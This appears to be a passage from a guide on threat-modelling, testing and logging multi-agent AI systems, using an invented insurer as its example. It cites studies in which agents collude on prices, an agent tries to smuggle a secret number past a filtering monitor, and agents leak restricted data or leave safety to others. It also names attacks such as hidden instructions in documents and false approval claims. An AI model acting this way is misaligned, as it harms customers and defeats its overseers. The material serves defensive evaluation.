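Accidents are easier to miss with OWASP's approach. Its entry on spreading false information is called "Cascading Hallucination Attacks", although the explanation includes an agent that simply misjudges a transaction. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) checked whether OWASP's guidance for groups of agents covered 17 further types of threat. They judged that it did not cover ten and only partly covered the other seven. The gaps included goals that change slightly at each handoff, a checking agent that inherits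 the power to act, and an agent that confuses messages from other agents with different roles. They chose threats they thought were missing, so these numbers do not measure how complete the guidance is overall.

OWASP has since narrowed the gap by publishing a separate Top 10 for agents in December 2025, with an entry for "Cascading Failures". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises these as errors in one agent that propagate across connected workflows, a description that does not require an attacker. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), names a real incident for six of the ten entries, but none for cascading failures or insecure communication between agents. This suggests that public evidence is thinner for failures between agents than for attacks on a single agent.

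*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to groups of agents. OWASP's agent guidance scored highest, at 65.3%, but that figure is not the share of threats it deals with, because no framework covered most of any one category. The frameworks did worst on non-determinism, the tendency of a system to respond differently to the same input. The researchers used AI to draft the list of threats and had an expert check it. Other specialists might have drawn up a different list, which could change the ranking.

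| Method | Starting point | Would find at the insurer | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Institute | Links and conditions of the deployment | Misread dates, false agreement, drifting labels | Hidden instructions in documents; discrimination |
| Berkeley Profile | Kinds of harm and degree of autonomy | Unfair fraud flags, loss of oversight | Helper agents that survive a shutdown |
| OWASP | What an attacker could exploit | Hidden instructions, forged messages | Labels that change meaning with no attacker |

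The insurer can combine all three methods. It makes sense to begin with the Gradient method, because its map of links is useful for the other two. The assessor can then check each link for OWASP's threats and use the Berkeley categories to make sure the register includes harms to customers as well as losses to the company.

### Where assessments go wrong

Scoring the agents one at a time is a mistake because it doesn't show whether they miss the same errors. Suppose the invented insurer has two versions, one with independent checks and one with a shared blind spot. In both, tests of single agents show that intake errs on 2% of claims and that each checking agent catches 30% of errors, yet the version with the shared blind spot lets through twice as many wrong claims. The assessor can detect this difference only by comparing which errors each agent missed or by running the agents together.

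A related mistake is to count an added supervising agent as an independent safeguard. Bisconti and colleagues warn that a supervising model can share the biases of the agents it watches, and that several supervisors can start to confirm one another's judgements. If the insurer's supervisor also runs on Model A, the assessor should assume that it shares the blind spot until a test shows otherwise.

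Diagrams can also mislead, because designers tend to draw only the messages they intended. At the insurer, such a diagram would show three arrows and omit nine links through the folder. An assessor should therefore map the links from the agents' actual permissions and compare that map with the designers' diagram. The assessor should also check permissions in combination. The intake agent cannot make payments and the payment agent cannot read customers' emails, so each looks safe alone, but together they can allow an email to trigger a payment.

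New controls can cause failures of their own. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe a security filter that cleans up a message and removes a detail the next agent needed. If the insurer added a filter to strip unusual text from customers' documents, the filter might block hidden instructions but also delete a handwritten note saying the damage happened in April. The assessor should map the filter like any other component and follow a few real claims through it before relying on it.

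## Testing the agents as one system

A risk register lists predicted failures. An organisation has to run its agents together to test those predictions, because a model that behaves well alone can behave differently in a group.

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o ambiguous requests, such as a trip to a city that shares its name with others. On its own, the model always asked what the user meant. The researchers then used the same model in a small travel pipeline and a small trading pipeline, where one agent interpreted the request and others made the bookings or placed the trades. They gave each pipeline two ambiguous requests, three times each, and the agents never asked for clarification. When a customer wanted "ARK funds" without saying which ones, the agents picked specific funds and ordered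 them.

Twelve runs of a 2024 model are weak evidence of how often current agents do this, but testing the model alone would have misled testers about both pipelines. The invented insurer's intake agent might ask about a date like "3/4" when a tester gives it a single claim, yet stop asking once its job is to hand a finished write-up to the assessment agent.

Reid and colleagues call this difference the agent-system evaluation gap. Group failures often take time to appear, spread and grow, so single question-and-answer tests generally miss them. Testers have to run all the agents together, with their tools and shared files, for many rounds.

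### From simulation to limited release

The 2025 guide by Reid and colleagues recommends testing in stages, so that early failures happen where they do little harm. It lists simulation, a sandbox (an environment cut off from real systems), a pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. The team's 2026 study adds that sandbox tests should start with few agents and few permitted actions. The hypothetical insurer could divide the work before full deployment like this:

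| Stage | What runs | What must hold before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The real agents handle made-up claims, while software plays the customers and the bank | Agents finish ordinary claims, and testers can explain every failure |
| Small sandbox | Two agents, then four, process copies of old claims without sending email or money | The agents stop planted errors before payment, and results agree with the simulation |
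| Realistic configuration | All four agents use the planned models, permissions and folder at 2,000 claims a day, with payments going to a dummy account | The highest plausible error rate is acceptable, reviewers keep up, and the stop button stops every agent |
| Limited release | The agents handle 50 real claims a day, and staff approve every payment | The agents' own error rate matches the sandbox |

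Even in the first stage, when the surroundings are simulated, the agents should have the same models, instructions and tools they will have in use, because rewording a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. Reid and colleagues suggest rewording the instructions without changing their meaning and running the simulation again. If the group then behaves very differently, the first result depended on the particular wording.

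Before it sees any results, the insurer should write down its conditions for moving to the next stage. Each stage should also confirm what the previous one found, and testers should investigate any disagreement before they continue, even when the results are better than expected. Suppose wrong payments fall from 1% in the sandbox to 0.1% in the limited release. The agents may have improved, or staff may have corrected the agents' mistakes before anyone counted them. The guide warns that close supervision during a pilot can hide coordination problems, so the insurer should record what the agents decided before a person stepped in.

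The guide also proposes a safety factor for simulations that may be too easy. If 0.5% of simulated claims go wrong and the insurer chooses a factor of four, it plans for 2%, or 40 wrong claims a day. The choice of factor is a judgement. The method fails when a simulation produces no errors, because four times zero is zero. In that case, the insurer can multiply the highest error rate that the test failed to rule out.

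### What makes a test valid

A test is valid if its result supports the decision that someone wants to base on it. The same system test can be valid for one decision and useless for another. Reid and colleagues distinguish five aspects of validity, which the invented insurer could check as follows:

- **Content:** the test covers the relevant cases. A thousand storm claims would leave out burst pipes, and with them the risk of leaking one neighbour's details to another.
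- **Criterion:** the result agrees with a trusted standard. The insurer can rerun last year's claims and compare the payments with those that experienced staff approved.
- **Construct:** the measure captures what it is supposed to capture. If testers scored teamwork by how often the agents agree, false consensus would earn a high score.
- **External:** the result holds outside the test. Claims typed by the insurer's own staff are probably tidier than customers' messages.
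- **Consequential:** the organisation has considered what happens if the test is wrong. A test that cannot detect underpayments might lead managers to remove the staff who would have noticed them.

External validity is especially hard to achieve for groups of agents because their decisions depend on what has built up in their environment. A system tested with an empty claims folder may behave differently once the folder holds six months of notes, labels and half-finished claims. The insurer could start the realistic stage with a copy of a well-used folder, which would also make it harder for the models to recognise that they are being tested.

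### Many rounds of interaction

Huang and colleagues simulated 15 settings. In one, three agents sold identical goods that cost 10 to produce. In each of ten rounds, every agent set a price and could message the others, and the cheapest seller won the sale. No instruction mentioned coordination. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices climbed or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the agents were also advised to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they had both that advice and a patient, long-term personality.

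A tester who looked at only one round would have seen a price but no trend. The experiment is too small to establish that the personality mattered. Even if the two sets of instructions had the same effect, a split as uneven as zero out of five for one and three out of five for the other would occur about one time in six.

The hypothetical insurer could let its four agents process 20,000 old claims, ten days of work, without clearing the folder. It would put the same 100 control claims near the beginning and the end. If the fraud agent queried 12 of them at the start and 4 at the end, testers could search the record for what changed, such as a new meaning of the label "verified".

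### Faults at the handoffs

Waiting for agents to make rare mistakes is slow, so testers can plant a known error and follow it through the system, a method called fault injection. Reid and colleagues suggest simulating corrupted outputs, late replies, contradictory tool results, malformed messages and agents that suddenly become unavailable. Testers then check whether the system stops the fault from spreading, makes it worse or recovers from it.

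This method can show how far the checks by the invented insurer's three later agents overlap, which its risk register left open. Each agent catches 30% of the intake agent's errors when tested alone. Suppose testers change the month in 100 claims after the claims leave the intake agent. About 34 wrong dates will get through if the checks are independent, and about 70 if all three agents miss the same errors. The planted dates have to resemble natural mistakes, since any agent might notice an impossible date such as 31 February.

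Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested handoffs and approvals on a larger scale. They built five simulated office workflows, each with a rule that the agents had to preserve, and ran them 1,158 times on models from seven vendors.

| Workflow | Failure | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Several service agents compensate one customer | The total exceeds a shared cap | 47 of 60 runs (78%) |
| A reviewer investigates an incident after a powerful vice-president wrongly blames a supplier | The official finding blames the supplier | 20% of 120 runs |
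| A discount request passes through summaries and records | The customer's email misstates whether anyone approved or submitted it | 38 of 150 runs (25%) |
| One agent asks a specialist agent for data on a user's behalf | Restricted data reaches the user | 70 of 90 runs (78%) |
| An agent assigns a contract review | The work bypasses the reviewer who has the necessary policy documents | 149 of 240 runs (62%) |

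In the compensation workflow, each agent could stay within its own limit while the group overspent. In the data workflow, the specialist had a way to check what the user was allowed to see, but did not use it for this purpose in any of the 90 runs.

For each run, Ma and colleagues recorded separately whether the failure was possible, whether an intermediate step went wrong, whether the agents broke the rule, whether the harm reached the final result, whether a later step stopped it, and whether the agents completed the task. A pass or fail result would have lost much of this information. In the discount workflow, wrong information appeared at a handoff in 96 cases, and in 60 of those a later step caught it before it reached the customer. The researchers could also see that the problem most often started in the status field of the customer database, where a designer could add a check.

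They then had AI agents repair each workflow and ran it 20 more times on one model. The original failure recurred in three of the 100 runs, all in the discount workflow. One successful repair passed the user's permissions along with each request, and the specialist still answered every time. However, new audits of the repaired workflows reported 30 other problems or possible problems. An organisation that fixes one handoff should therefore repeat the whole test.

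The researchers built these workflows to make particular failures visible, and the compensation workflow included a customer who tried to exploit the agents, so a real company shouldn't expect 78% of its cases to exceed a cap. The finding that failures recurred across vendors is more likely to apply to real companies. In four of the five workflows, every model failed at least once. No model was the safest in all five, so the invented insurer could not avoid these problems just by buying the top-ranked model.

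Handoffs can also distort information when nobody plants a fault. Huang and colleagues had one agent interpret a technical report, a second write an advertisement from that interpretation, and a third polish it. Across five products, the average distortion was between 5.7 and 7.3 on a ten-point scale. A score of 4 to 6 meant that the advertisement left out an important limitation, for example by presenting a watch tested only in pools as ready for the beach. The later agents did not receive the original report. The insurer can test for this weakness by running the same claims with and without giving the payment agent the customer's own message.

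### Adversarial tests

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers try to make the system fail. They might add a malfunctioning agent, give two agents contradictory goals, withhold a fact from one agent or impose an impossible deadline. Reid and colleagues advise that the testers work independently of the developers or earn rewards for finding real weaknesses, since developers also have a delivery date to meet.

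A small change to what some agents are told can change the whole system's result. Huang and colleagues had five agents prepare a treatment plan in sequence. The second agent recommended the plan that followed medical guidelines, and the third, playing a biased senior clinician, recommended a wrong one. The final plan was correct in all ten runs. The researchers then told the last two agents that the clinician was highly experienced, while reminding them that experts can be mistaken. With this change, the final plan was wrong in all ten runs.

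Ten failures against none is a clear effect for this prompt, but it comes from one artificial pipeline. Ma and colleagues found a weaker effect of the same kind. False blame fell from 20% to 1.7% when the person blaming the supplier was an intern rather than a powerful vice-president. A smaller test of 48 runs separated the job title from actual power over the reviewer. Power appeared to raise the error rate by 25 percentage points and the title did not, but the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

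The hypothetical insurer could copy this design. It would give the payment agent the same bad advice from "another agent" and from "the head of claims", with and without a threat to report delays. It could also test an invoice with hidden instructions and a customer who claims that someone has already approved the payment.

An attack that fails in testing may still succeed in further runs or with a different model. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, one agent tried to pass a secret number to a second agent past a third that blocked anything numerical. The attempt failed in all ten runs, but ten failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. The experiment also used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. The insurer should repeat unsuccessful attacks whenever it changes models.

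### Comparison with a single agent

Because a team's error rate alone doesn't show whether teamwork caused the errors, testers can compare it with the error rate of one agent doing the whole job with the same information, tools and budget.

In the sepsis experiment, teams caught far fewer cases than a single agent on the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues used two single-agent baselines: one agent received only the task, and another also received two sentences making it responsible for the safety of what it built. Several of the remedies they tested added safety wording to the team's instructions, so without the second baseline they couldn't have told whether a new team structure helped or only the added wording did.

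Only the combination of a written safety specification and a safety lead with authority to change any file worked reliably, including in the worst tenth of runs. The safety lead alone gave uneven results on two of the five models, though it did better than a group chat, which helped somewhat with two models. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Making every agent responsible for safety did not work, nor did requiring agents to report concerns to the manager.

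Across all five models, the single agent caught on average 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the team. To find out why, the researchers had an AI model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. After they accounted statistically for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to four points. This fits their explanation that agents in a team leave safety to others. It fit a second task less well, in which a news recommender had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. In that task, the combined remedy still left one model eight points behind its single-agent result.

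An insurer's claims system differs from a team of coders given two goals that can't both be met, so the finding is best treated as an idea to test. An inexpensive test would make one agent responsible for the whole payment decision, give all four agents a written definition of a safe payment, and compare the results with the present arrangement.

*Worse Together* covers agents that serve different people. In one of its four settings, four to sixteen researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared a limited overnight computing budget. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent coordinating for everyone achieved 64%. Larger teams also had more passive members. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen, so a test with four agents is a poor guide to how sixteen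 will behave.

Remedies that worked in one setting failed in another. Adding a team lead improved the use of the computing budget at every team size. In another setting, where agents placed group orders, the researchers repeated failed runs with only a lead allowed to check out. With Opus 5, 47% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers repeated the runs unchanged. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%. Anyone who tests a repair on past failures also needs to rerun them unchanged, because many failures disappear by chance.

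A team of agents can score higher than the single agent used as its reference point. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams booked urgent patients and rebooked those they displaced in 71% of cases, compared with 84% for the single coordinator agent. With stricter booking instructions, the teams reached 95%.

These settings resemble the shared calendars, budgets and code repositories that people already use, but the researchers deliberately made resources scarce and built the scenarios with AI, so the gaps are unlikely to be the same size in real use. The results are less relevant to the invented insurer's four agents, which share one principal, than to the system that would exist once customers send their own agents.

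### What another team needs to repeat a test

Language models' output is partly random, so a second team repeating the tests will not get the same text from each run. It should be able to get similar failure rates if it knows what the first team did.

| Kind of test | What to record |
|---|---|
| Every test | Exact model versions, instructions, tools and permissions; starting contents of folders and memories; order in which agents act; all runs, including discarded ones |
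| Many rounds | Number of rounds; rule for stopping; each message and file change with its time; results for control cases |
| Injected faults | Original and altered content; the link and moment of the change; expected response; where an agent caught the fault, or what the fault changed |
| Adversarial | What the testers knew and could access; full text of every attempt, including failures; hours spent |
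| Single-agent baseline | Information, time and money available to each version; any wording that only one version received |

Testers can make a system look safer by classing its failures as technical faults and discarding those runs. They should therefore set the rule for excluding runs before the test starts.

Even a perfectly documented test can be too large to repeat in full. *Worse Together* reports that running its 74 public scenarios once with every arrangement of agents takes about 370 hours, if the runs are done one after another, and uses 5.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). A second team could instead repeat a random sample of the runs and check the original logs for the rest.

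### How many runs are enough

Suppose the hypothetical insurer tests 300 claims and every one comes out right. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^300, which is 4.9% when *p* is 1%. The insurer can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

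| Independent runs without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Wrong claims a day, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 518 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| 100 | 3% | 59 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

A clean test of 300 claims would still be consistent with the insurer's earlier estimate of 14 wrong claims a day, because about one such test in eight would show no errors at that rate. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the insurer needs about 3,000 clean runs. The realistic stage could provide them in a day and a half, but the limited release, at 50 claims a day, would take 60 days.

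A single failure increases the number of runs needed. If one claim in 300 is wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.6%, and the insurer would need roughly 4,700 runs with only one failure to bring that limit down to 0.1%. Comparing a team with a single agent also takes many runs. If the team errs on 4% of claims and the single agent on 2%, testers need about 1,100 claims for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

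Adding more test runs is an impractical way to check for very rare disasters, such as a day's payments going to one wrong account. Reid and colleagues recommend provoking such failures with adversarial tests and injected faults.

These numbers assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the insurer reached 300 runs by processing 30 old claims ten times each. If a claim that goes right once always goes right, the insurer has learned about only 30 claims, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 1%.

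A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats per claim and *ρ* measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 to 1. With ten repeats and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55 independent ones, which gives a limit of roughly 5%. *ρ* can't be estimated from a test with no failures, because the results don't vary, so it is more cautious to count the number of different claims rather than the number of runs. Testing 300 claims once each is therefore better for this purpose than testing 30 claims ten times each.

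Sharing a model causes a related problem. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) studied groups of nine agents running on the same model. Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 7.25 tasks when each agent received a different number in its prompt, and 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Both arrangements used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were distributed among groups. Another model, Haiku, chose the same option in every arrangement, so further copies of it would have added almost no information.

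Results from one model may also not apply to the next. Ma and colleagues ran their compensation workflow six times on each of ten models, and the failure rate ranged from 33% to 100% depending on the model. As evidence about AI agents in general, those 60 runs are closer to ten observations than to 60. Likewise, if the invented insurer had 3,000 clean runs with Model A, version 3, it could not assume the same limit for version 4.

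Runs can also affect each other through leftover files. Testers should reset the folder and the agents' memories after each run, unless they are studying gradual change. In that case, the whole ten-day sequence of 20,000 claims counts as one run, because the claims share the same history.

### When the judge has the same blind spot

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, so testers often use an AI judge, a language model that reads them and decides whether something went wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's verdicts with people's on a representative sample, and repeating the comparison after any meaningful change to the system or the judge.

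A judge's high rate of agreement with human reviewers can be misleading. Suppose the hypothetical insurer tests 1,000 claims and 20 are wrong, 12 of them because of ambiguous dates. The judge also runs on Model A and misses all 12. It catches seven of the other eight and correctly passes the 980 good claims. Its verdicts match the human reviewers' on 98.7% of claims, but they give an error rate of 0.7% when the true rate is 2%. A second judge on the same model would probably confirm the wrong figure. The insurer should therefore measure how many known errors the judge finds, separately for each type of error.

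This problem affects how much weight the four experiments deserve. Srinivasan and colleagues counted missed sepsis cases directly from test data, and Ma and colleagues measured overspending from the payment ledger, so neither result depends on a judge's opinion. The explanation that agents left safety to others is less certain, because a Claude model identified that behaviour in transcripts from other Claude models. *Worse Together* also scored its main outcomes mechanically, but it used Claude models to decide whether agents had made up claims about people and did not check those verdicts against human ones. GPT-5 scored the advertisements for distortion.

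Requiring an AI judge to cite evidence makes its findings easier to check. Ma and colleagues had a model examine 100 transcripts, 44 of which contained a known failure. When the model had to cite specific steps in a fixed format, people could trace 80 of its 81 findings to the record. When it was asked only for a written report, it produced 87 findings, and people could trace only 42. A traceable citation shows that the step exists, but the judge may still have misread it.

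The choice of judge also matters. The first model flagged all 44 transcripts that contained a known failure, while another model using the same format flagged only 18. Before trusting a judge, the insurer should plant errors in some transcripts and see how many the judge finds. The insurer can use ordinary software for anything that software can check, such as whether a payment matches its approval, and have people read a random sample of the claims the judge passed.

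### Agents that do not exist yet

System testing cannot cover every agent that an organisation's system will meet. Next year, a customer may send the invented insurer a claim through software that nobody has written yet.

Testers can still cover classes of situation. The insurer does not need to know which company built a customer's agent to prepare for what that agent might send:

- a correct claim in an unfamiliar format
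- an honest mistake, or two messages that contradict each other
- no answer, a late answer or the same message hundreds of times
- a false statement that someone has approved a payment
- a document with hidden instructions

For each class, testers can vary the wording, timing and type of damage, and withhold some examples from the designers until the end. They can also withhold a whole class. If the agents cope with late and contradictory messages that the designers never prepared for, the insurer has some evidence that the agents can handle unfamiliar situations.

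This reply has limits, because an error rate measured on a sample applies only if future claims resemble the sample. An attacker who finds a flaw that affects one claim in a thousand will exploit it every time. Against attackers, the insurer therefore has to rely on rules that hold no matter who submits the claim, such as requiring a recorded approval before any payment. Testers can concentrate on trying to break those rules.

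Some classes will be missing from the list because nobody has thought of them. The limited release gives the insurer a chance to find them while staff still approve every payment. The insurer should turn each new kind of message into a test case before raising the daily limit.

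## Recording and supervising what agents do to one another

Once agents handle real work, nobody can plan every input or watch every exchange. The organisation needs a record of interactions detailed enough to reconstruct who did what, on whose authority and with what information. It also needs people who can monitor the agents while they run and stop them if necessary.

### What the record contains

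Reid and colleagues recommend logging the whole chain of execution: each agent's actions, the handoffs, the intermediate results and the context in which each agent acted. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, makes such logging mandatory. At the hypothetical insurer, the record of one handoff could look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 88214; 3 December 2026, 10:42:07 |
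| Event | Handoff through the claims folder |
| Sending agent | Intake, running copy 412; Model A, version 3; instructions version 12 |
| Receiving agent | Assessment, running copy 77; Model A, version 3; instructions version 9 |
| Principal and owner | The insurer; head of customer service |
| Parent task | Settle claim H-2291, which a customer's web form started |
| Information the sender had | Customer's message; two photographs |
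| What it passed on | Claim form, version 1: storm damage to roof, month "unclear"; stored copy and fingerprint |
| Permission used | Write to claims folder, granted 1 December by head of IT |
| Receiver's interpretation | "Date of damage unknown, so cover cannot be checked" |
| Outcome | Assessment agent paused the claim at 10:42:31 and asked the customer for the month |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The record also needs the number of the running copy, because several copies of the intake agent may work at once with the same model and instructions. If the record named only "intake", an investigator could not tell which copy had read which message.

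Reid and colleagues describe three ways an organisation can identify the agent at fault and still not know who was responsible for it. Several principals may share one account, an agent may serve several people without recording who each task was for, or nobody may have linked the agent's identity to an owner. For example, if all four of the insurer's agents logged in as "claims-bot", the bank's records would show that "claims-bot" had sent a payment, but not which agent sent it or which department was responsible.

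Designers are most likely to leave out the field that records how the receiver interpreted a message. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request accurately to a booking agent, but without a departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Neither the request nor the booking form contains an obvious error, so an investigator would find the cause much faster if the booking agent had recorded its assumption.

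The record also has to cover files, since agents can affect one another through them without exchanging a message. In the AI Village case, Reid and colleagues suggest that labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence it was based on would have distinguished Claude Sonnet's empty file from a real contact list. The invented insurer should therefore log each time an agent reads or changes something in the claims folder, as well as the three planned handoffs.

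### Form, detail, storage and privacy

A fixed form makes records easy to search and compare. Software can reject an entry that names no principal, or list every claim that one copy of an agent handled. But a form has no place for events its designers never expected. If the payment agent added a note that a customer "has been paid before without problems", a form with boxes only for dates and amounts would lose it. The insurer can use fixed fields for identity, time, permission and outcome, and keep the original text beside them.

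Keeping the original text takes more space than a summary, but an investigation may fail without it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Their software copied every request and response that passed between the agents and the language models. They then gave an AI investigator different parts of each record, along with the correct answer to the task, and asked it to name the agent and the step that caused the failure.

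| What the investigator could read | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the set-up (agents, instructions, tools, design) | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except what each agent received | 56% | 19% |
| Only what each agent produced | 54% | 17% |

Many organisations keep only outputs, because those are what staff and customers see. In this experiment, an investigator given only outputs would have lost almost half of its correct answers about the step. A summary written by one of the agents would probably be even worse, since the agent might leave out the very fact that it had misunderstood.

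Storage is a minor problem at the invented insurer. Three handoffs for each of its 2,000 daily claims make 6,000 records a day, or about 1.1 million in six months. At 20 kilobytes of text each, they would take up about 22 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Photographs would add much more, but the records can point to the copies already in the claims folder.

If each department keeps its own log, the logs need a common task number and synchronised clocks. If the fraud log's clock runs two minutes behind the assessment log's, an answer could appear to come before its question. A central log avoids this, but a thief or a careless employee could then expose everything at once. One compromise is a central index of who did what and when, with the messages in separate stores that fewer people can open. Ordinary software should write the entries, and the agents should have no permission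 to change them. This precaution is easier to justify after an OpenAI case from 2026 that involved falsified transcripts.

Keeping complete records conflicts with protecting privacy. Claims contain addresses, photographs of people's homes and sometimes medical details, and EU data-protection law allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. But some failures develop over months, and investigating them requires older records. If the fraud agent gradually stops questioning claims labelled "verified", for example, an investigator needs records from before the change.

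The insurer could keep the index for as long as a customer can dispute a claim and delete most full messages earlier, keeping a random sample with the personal details removed. Bank details need not enter the record if the agents work with placeholders. After the insurer deletes a message, someone can still use its fingerprint to confirm that a customer's copy is the one the agents received, but nobody can restore the message from it.

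### Logging duties under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after release, and support the deployer's monitoring during use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events to record for these three purposes.

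Article 12 does not mention handoffs. However, if the log of the invented health-pricing system left out the medical codes that one agent passes to another, it would be of little use for identifying the risk of a wrong price. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that when people work with AI, the usual logs of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The Article 12 duty is not yet in force, so its exact scope is still open to interpretation.

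Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial-services law keep the logs as part of the documentation that law requires. This group would normally include insurers.

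The six-month minimum does not apply to the home-insurance agents, which are outside the high-risk class. Six months would be too short for them anyway, because a customer might not discover that the insurer had paid for only half a roof until the next storm, which could come later than that.

The phrase "under their control" also matters to buyers, because if a vendor hosts the agents, the insurer may have no access to the logs unless the contract provides for it. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren points out that the Act gives deployers no framework for stating their logging requirements before they buy a system, and no standard way to check afterwards whether they have been met. Nugteren recommends records that let investigators reconstruct a sequence of interactions, with more detail and longer storage where the risk is higher.

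A written retention policy does not prove that the logs exist. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that mid-sized companies often cannot show that their policy covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The insurer can check whether its own logs exist and can be retrieved by asking an employee to produce the complete record of a claim from five months ago.

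### Tracing conventions

Companies that use software from several vendors need the vendors' logs to be compatible. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names and formats for records of what programs do. Its format divides a job into timed steps called spans, each of which can refer to the step that started it. That reference supplies the parent-task field in the insurer's record.

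OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover model calls, agent runs and tool calls. They include fields for the agent's name and identifier, the model and the amount of text processed. They leave out message content by default because it can be sensitive and bulky, but the operator can choose to record it. An insurer that accepted this default would not have the message content that proved valuable in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

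As of late 2025, the project still marked these conventions as under development, so field names could change. The conventions also had no dedicated field for the principal or for the approval behind an action. The insurer could add both, but another company's software might not recognise them. Shared files also make it harder to link one agent's actions to another's. When the intake agent starts the assessment agent directly, the software can pass on the task number automatically. When the fraud agent opens a file that the payment agent saved a week earlier, the software can connect the two events only if the file carries a reference to the step that created it.

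The European standards bodies are drafting two standards, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other specifically on logging by AI systems. Nannini and colleagues report that the first was still a confidential working draft in early 2026. An organisation that builds its logging now should therefore document its log fields and their meanings so that it can convert old records later.

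### Why a cause can stay unknown

Investigators may fail to find a cause because records are missing, because the decisive step is unclear, or because there was no decisive step.

Missing records are the easiest problem to fix. Zhang and colleagues' widely used 2025 collection, Who&When, contains 184 failures of multi-agent systems but mostly leaves out what each agent received. Chen and colleagues judged that the outputs alone were not enough to reliably trace at least 21% of these failures to a specific step. When they reran one of the systems to restore the missing inputs, the ambiguity in that case largely disappeared.

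Even with a complete record, people may disagree about which step was decisive. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Chen and colleagues choose a later agent if it was explicitly assigned to check for the mistake and missed it, since the system could still have recovered until then. If the invented insurer's current agents repeated the mistake in the roof claim, the intake agent would be responsible under the first rule, because it copied an ambiguous date without asking, but the assessment agent would be responsible under the second if its instructions told it to verify dates. An insurer that wants to count failures by agent has to choose one rule and state it.

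Experts who receive no such rule often disagree. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists examined every step of 289 runs and explained what the agent should have done instead. They differed over which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. Often they had different ideas of a good plan. One might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with a program. The paper therefore ranks the suspect steps by how many people flagged them. This suits repair work, because the designer can begin with the step that everyone considers wrong.

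Sometimes nobody can find a decisive step because none exists. For example, a gradual change in what the agents take "verified" to mean could let a false claim through, even though each agent acted reasonably on the information it had. The insurer would do better to change the meaning of the label than to look for an agent to blame.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how often failures have a decisive step in a simpler setting, where a single agent serves airline or retail customers. They checked each change the agent made to the database, and defined the decisive step as the first change after which correct actions could no longer produce the required result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had one, about 2% in retail and almost 40% for the airline. In most of the other failures, the agent stopped or handed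 the customer to a person while the goal could still be achieved. The study does not measure failures between agents, but it gives a reason not to use investigation forms that require staff to name a decisive step.

### How well AI finds the responsible agent

Investigating failures by hand is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts label each of the 184 failures in the Who&When dataset with the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. The labelling took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models given the same task identified the responsible agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the step in at most 14.2%.

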